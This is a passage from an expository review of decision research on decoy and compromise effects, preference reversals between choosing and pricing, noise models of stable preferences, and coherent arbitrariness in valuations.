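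Another possibility is that the added option makes one trade-off look like a bargain. This idea came from Simonson and Tversky, and *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) illustrates it with three cars. The first gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, the second gets 35 and costs $35,000, and the third gets 36 and costs $42,000. Moving from the first car to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, which looks low when moving from the second to the third costs $7,000 for just one more.

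People might instead compare the options two at a time on each attribute and count the wins. With only the cheap and good beers, the cheap one wins on price and the good one wins on quality, so they tie. When the decoy is added, the cheap beer has three wins, because it beats the decoy on both attributes and the good beer on price. The good beer has two, because it beats each of the others on quality. The decoy has one, on price against the good beer. A person who chooses by number of wins will therefore take the cheap beer, without deciding how much quality is worth.

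In *evidence accumulation* models, a person makes such comparisons one after another and adds the results to a running total for each option, until one total is high enough to decide the choice. Comparisons take time, so a decoy should matter less to someone in a hurry. *Context-effect bias in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.)* reports an attraction effect in monkeys choosing food, which disappeared when they had to choose quickly. Earlier studies found the same in people. Monkeys do not have to explain their choices, so the attraction effect does not require reasons that can be put into words, although such reasons may strengthen it in people.

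Counting wins cannot explain the compromise effect, because every beer has two wins when the $3.40 beer is the third option. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) similarly proves that a rule that adds up an option's rank on each attribute can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. A rule can favour the middle option only if it penalises a large disadvantage more than it rewards an equally large advantage. The two effects may therefore have different causes, even though adding one option can produce either.

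### Pictures instead of numbers

By 2014, the attraction effect was a standard example in marketing courses, but nearly all the experiments on it had described products with numbers. Frederick and his co-authors ran 38 studies to test whether it also occurred when people could see or taste the options. Several of these studies varied only whether one attribute appeared as a number or a picture. In the picture versions, a shaded part of a wheel showed the chance of winning a gamble, and a photograph showed the picture quality of a television. The table gives the target's share without and then with a decoy.

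| Choice | Number | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles (507 people) | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles (791 people) | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions (240 people) | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

The researchers found no significant attraction effect across the 27 studies in which people could taste, touch or see at least one attribute, or had only a verbal description of it. They also failed to reproduce a famous demonstration with magazine subscriptions. Dan Ariely reported in *Predictably Irrational* that 32 per cent of his MBA students chose a combined print and web subscription over a web-only one, and that 84 per cent did so when a print-only subscription was also offered at the same price as the combined one. When Frederick and his co-authors made the offer to 256 picnickers, adding the print-only option slightly reduced the share choosing the combined subscription, from 26 to 23 per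 cent.

Yang and Lynn reached a similar conclusion in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014). They tried to produce the effect 91 times with 23 kinds of product and succeeded 11 times, significantly less often than expected if the effect were as dependable as people believed. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller.

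Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy has little influence on someone who clearly prefers one of the other options, and that the effect occurs when prior preferences are weak. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote this reply and consider it a limitation of the whole literature that it had studied only people who were close to indifferent. Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, argued that the effect should be absent when other considerations matter more or when people are unlikely to notice that one option dominates another. He maintained that it often appears in well-designed studies and in real markets, especially when price is one of the attributes. He also criticised the accuracy of some of the replications.

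These replies explain many of the failures. Someone who dislikes grape drinks will not choose one because a weaker grape drink is next to it. The replies are less convincing about the gambles. The options were the same in both formats, and without a decoy the target's share was closer to half when people saw a wheel. Dominance may be harder to spot on a wheel, but Frederick and colleagues still found no effect when they had people estimate the probabilities as numbers before choosing. A similar experiment with televisions did find a small effect, from 34 to 41 per cent. Pictures do not always prevent attraction, either. *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects* reports that decoys raised the target's share from 54 to 65 per cent overall, though not in all four of its tasks.

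### When a bad option hurts its neighbour

Sometimes a decoy lowers the share of the option it resembles, which Frederick and his co-authors call a *repulsion effect*. When people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, 53 per cent chose grape. When a watery grape drink was also available, 39 per cent chose the normal grape. That result could be due to chance (p = .06), and the fall in the television experiment with photographs did not recur when the researchers repeated the experiment online with about 4,000 people. But later experiments have also found repulsion. Psychologists have plausibly suggested that an unpleasant product can put people off similar ones, as a mediocre French meal might make a good French restaurant less tempting.

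Repulsion violates regularity only if the competitor's share rises above what it was without the decoy. The people who gave up normal grape might have moved to cherry, raising its share above the original 47 per cent and violating regularity. Or they might have moved to the watery version, which would be an ordinary similarity effect, consistent with regularity. Either way, a theory that allows a decoy to help or hurt its neighbour makes no useful prediction unless it specifies when each will happen.

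### Brands and bottles of wine

*Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, a 1995 meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee, found that decoys reduced the share of low-quality competitors more than that of high-quality ones. Independence failed throughout the studies, but regularity failed only when the decoy supported the higher-quality brand. A shop might therefore have more success using a decoy to move customers up to a better beer than down to a cheaper one.

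In the largest test so far, *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain. They identified 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings on a wine app. They compared how often customers bought each wine when it dominated the average of the other wines on offer and when it did not. Dominating that average shifted preference by roughly 1 per cent, and the size of the shift depended on how often customers had bought wine before.

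A shift of one per cent in a supermarket's wine sales is worth a lot of money, but it is far smaller than the shifts in the 1980s experiments. Nobody assigned the wines to shops at random, so some of the difference could reflect differences between the shops' customers. The researchers also had no record of what was on the shelves, so they inferred it from what other people bought in the same shop that day. Errors in those inferences could make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

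### Learning from what is on offer

Option-set effects would not be evidence that people construct their preferences if people were drawing sensible conclusions from the options. A shopper who knows nothing about calculators might take the middle one because she assumes that shops stock models on either side of what most customers need. Huber and colleagues suggested that a decoy could work in a similar way, since someone who assumes that every beer in a shop is popular may take two similar beers as a sign of what other people like. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) likewise models a dominated option as providing information in favour of the option that dominates it. Like the second music dictionary in Hsee's experiment, the extra option would change what people believe but not their underlying preferences.

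In *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025) showed that people can learn to use decoys as clues. In each of 40 rounds, 302 participants chose one of three shapes and earned its area minus its price. One of the three was always a decoy for another, meaning that it was smaller and more expensive than that shape. In 28 of the rounds, the researchers varied how often the shape with the decoy was the best choice, so that the decoy was a good clue for some participants and a poor one for others. In the other 12 rounds, the shape with the decoy was equally likely to be the best or the second best. The better the clue had been for participants, the more often they chose the shape with the decoy in those 12 rounds.

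The participants saw the payoffs after every round, and each round had a correct answer. Shoppers rarely get such clear feedback, and there is no correct answer to how much quality is worth 80 cents. The experiment shows that inference can produce an attraction effect, but not that it produced the earlier ones. Simonson's students had less to infer than most shoppers, because he told them the range of each attribute across the market. They knew that calculators had between 6 and 98 functions, but the one with 16 still became more popular when it was the middle option of three.

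People can infer even less from a decoy when the options are gambles, because a gamble consists only of a probability and a prize. In the first experiment in the table of pictures and numbers, the target was a 28 per cent chance of $516 and the decoy was a 23 per cent chance of $507. The decoy contains no information about the target, yet it doubled the target's share of choices when people saw the probabilities as numbers. Simonson mentions two other studies that found an attraction effect when participants played a gamble they had chosen, with real money at stake.

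A person in these experiments could still be unsure how to weigh a bigger prize against a better chance of winning. If seeing a decoy settles that for her, she has constructed her preference from the options in front of her. But swaying only 14 people in every hundred was enough to double the target's share, and most of the others may have had a preference that no decoy would have changed.

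## Could a stable preference measured with noise produce the same reversals?

A person with a fixed preference between two gambles could still appear to reverse it if she makes mistakes when reporting it. This is the most serious alternative to the constructive account because it keeps both transitivity and procedure invariance. If choosing and pricing were equally noisy, the two kinds of reversal would be about equally common, so noise can explain why one kind is more common only if one task is noisier than the other.

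### How noise alone can produce a gap

Suppose a gamble is worth exactly $10 to a woman, but her judgement of its worth varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution centred on $10. An experimenter offers her a choice between the gamble and $11 in cash. When she chooses, her judgement has a standard deviation of $1, so she values the gamble at less than $11 and takes the cash 84 per cent of the time. When she names a price for the gamble instead, the standard deviation is $2, so she prices it below $11 only 69 per cent of the time.

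Her choices make her look more cautious than her prices do, although her preference never changed. Her answers also conflict more often in one direction than the other. If her errors in the two tasks are independent, she takes the cash but prices the gamble above $11 in 26 per cent of cases (0.84 × 0.31), and takes the gamble but prices it at $11 or less in 11 per cent (0.16 × 0.69).

The direction of the gap depends on the offer. If the experimenter offers $9, she takes the cash 16 per cent of the time but prices the gamble below $9 in 31 per cent of cases, so her choices look less cautious than her prices. In both examples, her choices and her prices favour the same option more than half the time. Noise of this kind can shrink a majority but cannot reverse it, and researchers can test that prediction.

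### Preferences that cover a range

People can choose differently when they face the same choice again. Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe an experiment that Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee published in 1951. Participants could accept or refuse a gamble with a one in three chance of losing 5 cents and a two in three chance of winning a prize, and they faced each prize up to 14 times. One participant never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, he accepted some of the time, and more often as the prize grew.

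Kenneth MacCrimmon and Maxwell Smith argued in 1986 that imprecise preferences could explain preference reversals. Suppose the P-bet is a 70 per cent chance of £15 and the $-bet is a 30 per cent chance of £40. Someone unsure what these bets are worth could reasonably name any price up to £15 for the P-bet and up to £40 for the $-bet. She therefore has much more room to overprice the $-bet.

MacCrimmon and Smith noticed that when people answer in probabilities instead of money, the P-bet has the wider range of sensible answers. Asked what chance of winning £60 would be as good as each gamble, a person can sensibly say anything up to 70 per cent for the P-bet, but only up to 30 per cent for the $-bet. The opposite kind of reversal should then replace the usual one. David Butler and Graham Loomes tested this in 2007 and, according to Loomes and Pogrebna, found some evidence that people's uncertainty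 about their own preferences varied as MacCrimmon and Smith had supposed. The usual pattern of reversals also disappeared when people answered in probabilities.

Scale compatibility predicts much the same result, because a question about probabilities should lead people to give probabilities more weight. Changing the units therefore cannot decide between the two explanations. In both the imprecise-preference and constructive accounts, a person has no exact rate at which she would trade a better chance for a bigger prize. The accounts differ on whether her answers vary around a stable centre, and whether that centre stays the same when the question changes.

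People usually take longer over close decisions, so decision times offer another way to look for imprecision. In 2016, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used them to test a model that combined noisy evaluations with overpricing of $-bets. In the model, people are most likely to reverse when the two gambles seem about equally good, so the choices involved in reversals should be slow, and they were. When participants ranked the gambles instead of pricing them, the usual one-sided pattern disappeared, but the predictions about decision times still held. This suggests that noise affects which choices end up in a reversal, while pricing makes the reversals go mostly in one direction. People working out a preference on the spot would also be expected to choose slowly, so the decision times do not rule out construction.

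### Prices that nobody has to name

Noise can also make consistent preferences look circular. Loomes and Pogrebna give the example of a person who values the P-bet and the $-bet at the same sum of money, but whose judgement of the $-bet varies more. A researcher who doesn't know this sum offers her a larger one as the alternative to each bet. She prefers the $-bet to the money 27 per cent of the time and the P-bet to the money only 7 per cent of the time. When choosing between the bets, she picks each half the time. The chance that she prefers the $-bet to the money, the money to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13 per cent. The chance of the opposite circle is about 3 per cent. In a group of 100 people like her, a standard test would find a significant tendency to choose in circles, as regret theory predicts, although none of them has circular preferences.

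Loomes and Pogrebna addressed this by having people make the same choices repeatedly. For each gamble, they looked for the sum of money that a person would choose over it half the time, which serves as a price the person never has to name. Most people's answers varied, but the preferences behind them were mostly transitive. When prices were inferred from these repeated choices, the usual reversals largely disappeared, and the few that remained were small. When the same people priced the gambles directly, with a standard incentive to be truthful, they reversed very often in the usual direction. They priced all the gambles higher than their choices implied.

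Random error would have faded with repetition in both tasks, so it cannot explain why direct prices differed so much from inferred ones. The experiment supports the 1990 diagnosis, which attributed the reversals mainly to overpricing. But it also makes it hard to argue that people had no order of preference, since dozens of separate choices revealed one. Someone who thinks preferences are constructed can reply that all those choices used the same response mode, and that a constructed preference can also look consistent within one mode.

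### Which results a stable preference allows

Researchers usually test whether preferences are stable by comparing the percentage of people who choose the safer option with the percentage who value it more highly. If the percentages differ, they conclude that preferences changed with the question. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that this test is valid only if people's errors follow the same distribution in both tasks. They also work out which results a stable preference can produce when the distributions differ.

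In one model, each person has a single true indifference value for a gamble. Whether she is choosing or valuing, she acts on that value plus a random error that averages zero in each task. Requiring only that the errors average zero is too weak an assumption to rule anything out. Suppose the gamble is worth $10 to her and the alternative is $11 in cash. When she chooses, she underestimates the gamble by $2 four times out of five and overestimates it by $8 the rest of the time. When she values it, she overestimates it by $2 four times out of five and underestimates it by $8 the rest of the time. Her errors average zero in both tasks, yet she chooses the cash 80 per cent of the time and values the gamble below $11 only 20 per cent of the time.

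O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore assume that errors are symmetric, so that a person is as likely to be $2 too high as $2 too low. Each individual's choices and valuations must then favour the same option more than half the time, as in the $10 gamble with normal errors. A group's choices and valuations can still favour different options, because its members can differ. For example, half of a group might prefer the safer option and always choose it, but value it so erratically that only half of their valuations favour it. The other half might prefer the riskier option and value it accurately, but choose at random. Overall, 75 per cent of choices would favour the safer option but only 25 per cent of valuations would, even though nobody's preference had changed.

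This group is rather contrived, because people with opposite preferences also have opposite patterns of error. O'Donoghue and colleagues rule it out by assuming that errors are unrelated to preferences. Let C be the share of choices that favour the safer option, and V the share of valuations that do. Under this assumption, if C is larger than V, a stable preference requires V to be at least the smaller of C/2 and 2C − 1. If preferences are also spread symmetrically around the average, which is their strongest assumption, C and V must both be above half or both below it, as they would be for a single person.

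They compared these limits with 323 earlier experiments, 314 of them from studies of preference reversals. The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72 per cent of the experiments. The usual test finds a significant difference between the two shares in 67 per cent. The table shows how few experiments conflict with a stable preference under the weaker requirements.

| What the researchers assume besides stability | What the shares must satisfy | Experiments outside the limits | Significantly outside |
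|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric errors | They differ by at most 50 points | 11% | 3% |
| Errors also unrelated to preferences | V is at least the smaller of C/2 and 2C − 1 (when C is larger) | 16% | 9% |
| Preferences also symmetric | Both are above half or both below | 45% | 20% |

Even under the strongest assumptions, only a fifth of the experiments differ significantly from what stable preferences could produce. This undermines a common argument for construction, which infers a change in preference directly from a difference in percentages. It is much weaker evidence that preferences are stable. The strongest assumptions still allow half of all possible combinations of C and V, so about half of a random set of results would fall within the limits, and only 55 per cent of the experiments did. The experiments also averaged only about 100 participants, so many results outside the limits were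 too imprecise to reject stability.

### The 1990 study under the new test

O'Donoghue and colleagues develop their main argument for a gamble and a sure sum, but an appendix shows that the same limits hold in studies where people price two gambles separately. The true preference is then the difference between what the two gambles are worth to a person, and the valuation error combines her errors in both prices.

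In the 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, participants chose the P-bet 74 per cent of the time but gave it the higher price only 34 per cent of the time. These shares are on opposite sides of 50 per cent, so they violate the strongest requirement. They also narrowly violate the middle one, since a choice share of 74 per cent requires a valuation share of at least 37 per cent. They satisfy the weakest requirement because they are only 40 points apart. The delayed payments in the same study, with shares of 74 and 25 per cent, give the same three results, but their 49-point gap is within a point of violating the weakest requirement.

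A defender of stable preferences could still explain the 1990 figures in several ways. People who preferred the P-bet might have made different kinds of errors from people who preferred the $-bet, or the errors might have been asymmetric. The figures also pool several pairs of gambles, and an average can violate a limit that every pair satisfies. The strongest requirement may also fail if people make their errors in judging a gamble's utility instead of its cash value. O'Donoghue and colleagues construct a small population with stable preferences and symmetric errors of this kind, in which 62.5 per cent of choices but only 37.5 per cent of valuations favour the safer option.

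The new test can also be too lenient. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment of 1971, students chose the P-bet about half the time and gave it the higher price in 12 per cent of cases. Although this is one of the most striking gaps in the literature, the test does not rule out noise, because a choice share of one half is compatible with any valuation share below it. But noise could explain the result only if nearly all the students preferred the $-bet and chose almost at random, which does not fit the strong preferences they reported. The percentages do not include this kind of information about individuals.

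### Choices and valuations from the same people

Two recent studies that McGranaghan and colleagues designed for other purposes contain better data. The same people made choices and valuations, and O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted the results into 84 groupings with an average of about 815 people each. Everyone in a grouping valued the same gamble and made a related choice in which the researchers varied one amount at random. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, which let them estimate each grouping's average preference from its choices and compare it with the average from its valuations.

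If preferences were stable, the two averages would be equal. They differed significantly in 77 per cent of the groupings by one statistical method and 82 per cent by another, but not in a consistent direction. Choices implied more caution than valuations in 54 per cent of the groupings by the first method and 48 per cent by the second.

This seems to contradict a simpler comparison of the same data, in which the safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 80 per cent of experiments. Noise can reconcile the two findings. The researchers estimate that choices varied about twice as much as valuations, the reverse of the example with the $10 gamble. In about 70 per cent of the observations, the average valuation implied that the safer option wasn't attractive enough, so most people should have turned it down. Very noisy choices would bring the share who took it closer to half, which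 would make erratic choices look like caution. If the standard deviations in the example are swapped and the offer is $9, the woman takes the cash 31 per cent of the time but prices the gamble below $9 only 16 per cent of the time.

The differences between the averages were systematic, though. Choices tended to imply more caution than valuations when people compared a sure sum with a gamble that had two outcomes, and less caution when the gamble had three. There was no overall tendency when people compared two gambles with two outcomes each. Choices also implied relatively more caution when the riskier option's chance of winning was small compared with the safer option's. A $-bet is an option of this kind, so the result fits the older finding that people value $-bets more highly than their choices imply.

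O'Donoghue and colleagues warn that each of their tests could fail because of the added assumptions. The valuations were somewhat skewed, with a median $2.77 above the mean, so the assumption of normality is not quite right. Another test did not assume normality, but it also gave a result that stable preferences do not predict. It used people whose valuation of the gamble almost exactly equalled the amount on offer. When that amount was low by the group's standards, these people had probably undervalued the gamble by mistake, and it was probably worth more to them than the offer. Fewer than half of them should therefore have chosen the safer option, but 55 per cent did. This test still assumes symmetry, so the skew is a problem here too.

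These data count against the readout assumption, because a common preference plus unbiased error does not fit most of the groupings. But people do not construct their preferences from nothing each time. The researchers estimate that the correlation between a person's underlying preferences in the two tasks was at least 0.3 to 0.4 in most groupings, so someone who is cautious when choosing tends to be cautious when valuing. None of this directly tests the classic reversal, because participants valued the gambles by filling in lists of choices and did not price a P-bet and a $-bet separately.

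### Errors that lean one way

If unbiased error does not fit, a theorist can still keep the stable preference and let the errors be biased. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that the bias comes from comparisons that are hard to make. In their model, two options are easy to compare if one is much better overall, and hard to compare if they differ a lot in their details. For a gamble and a sure sum, and for someone who values money in proportion to its amount, the ease of comparison depends on

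|average payoff of the gamble − sure sum| / average distance between the gamble's payoff and the sure sum.

This ratio is 1 when there is no trade-off and 0 when the options are equally good. For example, a 94 per cent chance of $4.75 (the P-bet) and a 19 per cent chance of $23.50 (the $-bet) are each worth about $4.47 on average, or about $1.47 more than a sure $3. The P-bet pays either $1.75 more than $3 or, rarely, $3 less, an average distance of about $1.83. The $-bet pays either $20.50 more or, usually, $3 less, an average distance of about $6.33. Dividing $1.47 by these distances gives a ratio of 0.80 for the P-bet and 0.23 for the $-bet, so the $-bet is much harder to compare with money.

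A person who can't tell how a gamble compares with the prices on a list will tend to value it near the middle of the range of values that aren't obviously wrong. For the $-bet, that range is $0 to $23.50, so her valuation rises from $4.47. For the P-bet, the range is $0 to $4.75, so her valuation falls, if it changes at all. When she chooses directly between the gambles, she makes errors but doesn't have this bias. This is MacCrimmon and Smith's idea with a formula for how much of the range people use.

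The formula predicts which choices people find hard. In a set of nearly 10,000 lottery problems, people who faced the same problem twice changed their answer 16 per cent of the time when the ratio was highest and almost 30 per cent of the time when it was lowest. They also took longer and felt less certain when the ratio was low.

Shubatt and Yang then tested reversals with 151 people. Most chose gambles like the P-bet over gambles like the $-bet. Those who valued the gambles in money put higher average values on the $-bets, as usual. Others stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each gamble. They put higher average values on the P-bets, which agreed with the choices. The median valuations followed nearly the same pattern. That counts against a model by Pavlo Blavatskyy, which explains reversals by random error but requires the median valuations to agree with what most people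 choose.

Participants reported 56 per cent more uncertainty about $-bets than about P-bets when they answered in money, but 16 per cent less when they answered in probabilities. Among those who answered in money, people with above-median uncertainty reversed about 16 percentage points more often than the rest, although this difference could be due to chance (p = .065).

A second experiment, with 152 people, tested the same idea on delayed payments. People usually chose a payment like $8.25 in 30 days over one like $27 in 750 days, but gave the later payment a higher value in present dollars. When they stated how long a delay would make $27.50 equally attractive, they favoured the earlier payment. Scale compatibility would also predict this, since the answer was in days. These experiments support the idea that the usual reversals depend on the units of the answer, but they don't show that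 difficulty is the reason.

### Four equivalent formats, four patterns

A later experiment separates the two explanations better. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, had 252 people value four pairs of gambles. The safe gamble in each pair had a 20 per cent chance of winning, and the risky one offered a smaller chance of $30 with the same average payoff. The most unequal pair was a 20 per cent chance of $3 and a 2 per cent chance of $30. The most similar pair was a 20 per cent chance of $27 and an 18 per cent chance of $30.

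Participants valued each gamble in four formats. In two, they stated the prize that would make a 20 or 50 per cent chance of winning as good as the gamble. In the other two, they stated the chance of winning $30 or $40 that would be as good as the gamble. Anyone who prefers more money and better odds should put the gambles in the same order every time. The table shows which gamble most people valued more highly.

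| What people stated | Two unequal pairs (risky gamble wins 2% or 4% of the time) | Two similar pairs (risky gamble wins 16% or 18% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Prize, at a 20% chance | Risky | Safe |
| Chance of winning $30 | Safe | Risky |
| Prize, at a 50% chance | Risky | Risky |
| Chance of winning $40 | Safe | Safe |

Each format produced a different pattern. Differences between people could explain these majorities, as in the group whose members had opposite preferences and opposite errors. Shubatt and Yang therefore checked how often individuals contradicted themselves. If errors are unbiased, each format should give a person's true order more than half the time. If the errors in two formats are also unrelated, the formats should disagree at most half the time.

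Shubatt and Yang report how many people ordered a pair of options differently in two formats, for twelve comparisons in which the majority preference changed between formats. The share was above half in all twelve comparisons, significantly so in six. For the most unequal pair, 66 per cent of people gave different orders when they stated a prize at a 20 per cent chance and when they stated a chance of winning $30, and 73 per cent did so between the other two formats. Unbiased noise around a stable preference cannot make more than half of people contradict themselves, however much people differ.

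Hard comparisons can explain the pattern. When people value gambles by naming a prize to be won with a 20 per cent chance, a 20 per cent chance of $3 is trivial to value. The answer is $3, and the researchers filled it in themselves. A 2 per cent chance of $30 is much harder to value this way, so people's answers drift up towards the middle of the range and they overvalue this risky gamble. When people instead state a chance of winning $30, the risky gamble becomes trivial to value and they overvalue the safe one. For the similar pairs, the answers drift down instead of up, and both results reverse.

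Scale compatibility explains these results less well. In two of the formats people answer with an amount of money, so both should give the prize extra weight and favour the risky gamble. Yet for the similar pairs, a majority favoured the safe gamble in one of these formats and a majority favoured the risky gamble in the other. The evidence from individuals is weaker, because only 53 per cent contradicted themselves between the two formats, which is not significantly more than half.

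Shubatt and Yang's 2026 model comes closer than earlier theories to a single correction that works across many ways of asking. Such a correction would suggest that people report an existing preference with bias rather than construct one when asked. The model adds one number to a standard utility function and derives the bias in every format from it. It also predicted that reversals between delayed payments would vanish when people answered in days, and they did. A theory in which people construct a new preference for each format would give no reason to expect either result, unless it also specified how people construct their answers.

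But the model predicts the four patterns correctly for a range of underlying attitudes to risk, so the experiment cannot show which gamble any of the 252 people really preferred. Shubatt and Yang assume a stable preference in order to interpret the data. They also assume that a person has to infer what a gamble is worth to her from the comparisons that the question presents, rather than knowing it directly. Constructive accounts describe the process in much the same way, but they do not assume that the gamble has a true value to her.

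## Do reversals show that there was no preference to find?

Shubatt and Yang could not tell which gamble any of their participants really preferred. A defender of the constructive account would say that there was nothing to tell, because the participants had no preference until someone asked. Getting from preference reversals to that conclusion takes six steps:

1. A person ranks two options one way when she chooses and the other way when she prices them, and random error does not explain the conflict.
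2. The two questions are equivalent, so if she had a preference and reported it accurately both times, her answers would agree.
3. Therefore at least one answer does not accurately report a prior preference.
4. Neither answer has a better claim than the other to be her real preference.
5. Therefore she had no preference between these options before the questions.
6. Therefore people in general form their preferences when someone asks for them.

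The first two steps hold up fairly well for gambles. Unbiased noise can explain many of the percentages in older studies, but it can't explain a group in which most people contradict themselves. The odds and prizes describe a gamble completely, so a second question about it gives no new information. The second step is weaker for Hsee's dictionaries and CD players, because seeing another option taught people what counted as a good one.

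Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but it establishes little. If two witnesses disagree about whether a traffic light was red, at least one of them is wrong, but the light still had a colour. Adding step 4 does not establish step 5 either, because the light had a colour even if nobody can tell which witness to believe.

Step 6 would be too broad even if step 5 were true of gambles. Slovic does not take step 6, because he limits the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. But for those options, he takes seriously the idea that there may be no full ranking to discover. He quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested in 1991 that people have many goals with no common measure, so their ordering of options may be only partial and "there exists nothing to be maximized".

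If a person had a preference before being asked, something should reveal it. Researchers have looked for it in repeated choices, practice, people's experience of what they chose, and careful reflection.

### Asking the same thing many times

When Loomes and Pogrebna had people choose repeatedly between gambles and sums of money, most of the preferences behind the choices formed a consistent order. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, adapted the method to delayed payments and got a less clear result. Participants chose four times between £1,600 in 18 months and £2,500 in five years. They also chose four times between each payment and each of eleven immediate sums, from £400 to £1,400, and stated what each payment was worth to them now. All the payments were imaginary.

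Li and Loomes allowed for the variability of people's answers and still found reversals about as common as in the 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman. But people's choices often formed cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. People also valued both payments more highly than their choices implied. If choices do not form a consistent order, a researcher cannot treat them as the true preference and blame the conflict entirely on the prices.

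Li and Loomes also found two weaknesses in the 1990 diagnosis, which attributed most reversals to overpricing of the $-bet or the later payment. The diagnosis covered only reversals in which the sure sum fell between the person's two prices, which left out just under half of those with gambles and almost two-thirds of those with delayed payments. It also could not detect overpricing of the P-bet. To show that someone has overpriced a gamble, an experimenter has to offer her less than her price and see her choose the money over the gamble, but in the reversals it covered, the sure sum was always more than her price for the P-bet.

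### Practice and discovery

Charles Plott, one of the economists who had tried to discredit preference reversals in 1979, later offered a way to accept them without giving up stable preferences. His *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) set out the *discovered preference hypothesis*. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) summarises it as the claim that each person has coherent preferences, but biases can keep her from acting on them when a task is unfamiliar. With enough incentive and experience, she makes considered choices that reflect what she wanted all along. On this view a reversal is a beginner's mistake, and step 4 is false because the practised answer better reflects her preferences.

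In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel list several experiments in which choices became more rational with experience, but they acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. In tests that Sugden and his colleagues ran in the late 1990s and early 2000s, people often kept violating expected utility theory after repeated practice with real incentives. Results also differ across market experiments on preference reversals. Reversals faded in Cox and Grether's repeated auctions but mostly remained in the later ones that Loomes and colleagues ran.

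In a published comment on Plott's paper, Daniel Kahneman raised a different objection to the hypothesis. He argued that it treats rational behaviour as needing no explanation and uses psychology only to explain mistakes. He compared this to a theory of vision that explained illusions but took accurate sight for granted. People's overestimates of distance in fog show that they use blur to judge distance, and the same cue presumably helps them when the air is clear. Similarly, whatever leads someone to overprice a $-bet may also produce her sensible prices for other gambles, so it would be odd to count only the sensible ones as her own.

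People can learn to be consistent without getting any closer to what they want, so a better test would give them different starting points and see whether their answers converge with practice.

### Orderly prices from an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, ran experiments that allow such a test. In the first, 55 business students saw six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. The table gives the average prices students named for four of the products.

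| Product | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as students with low ones. Yet more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and his co-authors call this *coherent arbitrariness*, because the level of the prices is arbitrary but their order makes sense.

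They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. She could say yes or no if asked whether she would pay $25 for the average wine. If she happens to say yes, she must also be willing to pay $25 for the rare wine, and every price she names afterwards has to be consistent with that first answer. Her answers will look as if they came from a settled valuation, although the first one could easily have been different.

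Students might have taken the number as a clue to a product's value, so the later experiments used an unpleasant noise that people heard before pricing it. In one, 132 participants listened to a 30-second sample. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the least they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for an average of 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between them did not shrink over nine rounds.

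Another experiment replaced individual pricing with auctions, in which the three lowest bidders heard the noise and received the fourth-lowest bid. The 53 participants bid in groups of six to eight, and everyone in a group had considered the same starting amount, either 10 cents or $1. According to the discovered preference hypothesis, the two sets of groups should have moved towards the same price. Bids converged within each group, but the gap between the two sets remained. People in the $1 groups earned an average of 59 cents per noise, compared with 8 cents in the 10-cent groups. Bidders could therefore come to agree on a price without finding out what silence was worth to them.

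The starting number did not seem to change how bad people thought the noise was. In a version with longer noises, 90 students used the first three digits of their social security numbers as a starting price. Those with numbers above the median asked for an average of $5.76, compared with $3.55 for the rest. The students then ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Those with higher numbers did not rank the noise as more annoying. This suggests that the students had an opinion of the noise but no settled rate for turning it into money, though a null result from 90 people is not strong evidence.

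Measures other than money have this problem too. Ariely and colleagues had 59 people choose between hearing the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would endure an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes. Both groups would endure more noise to avoid a larger drink.

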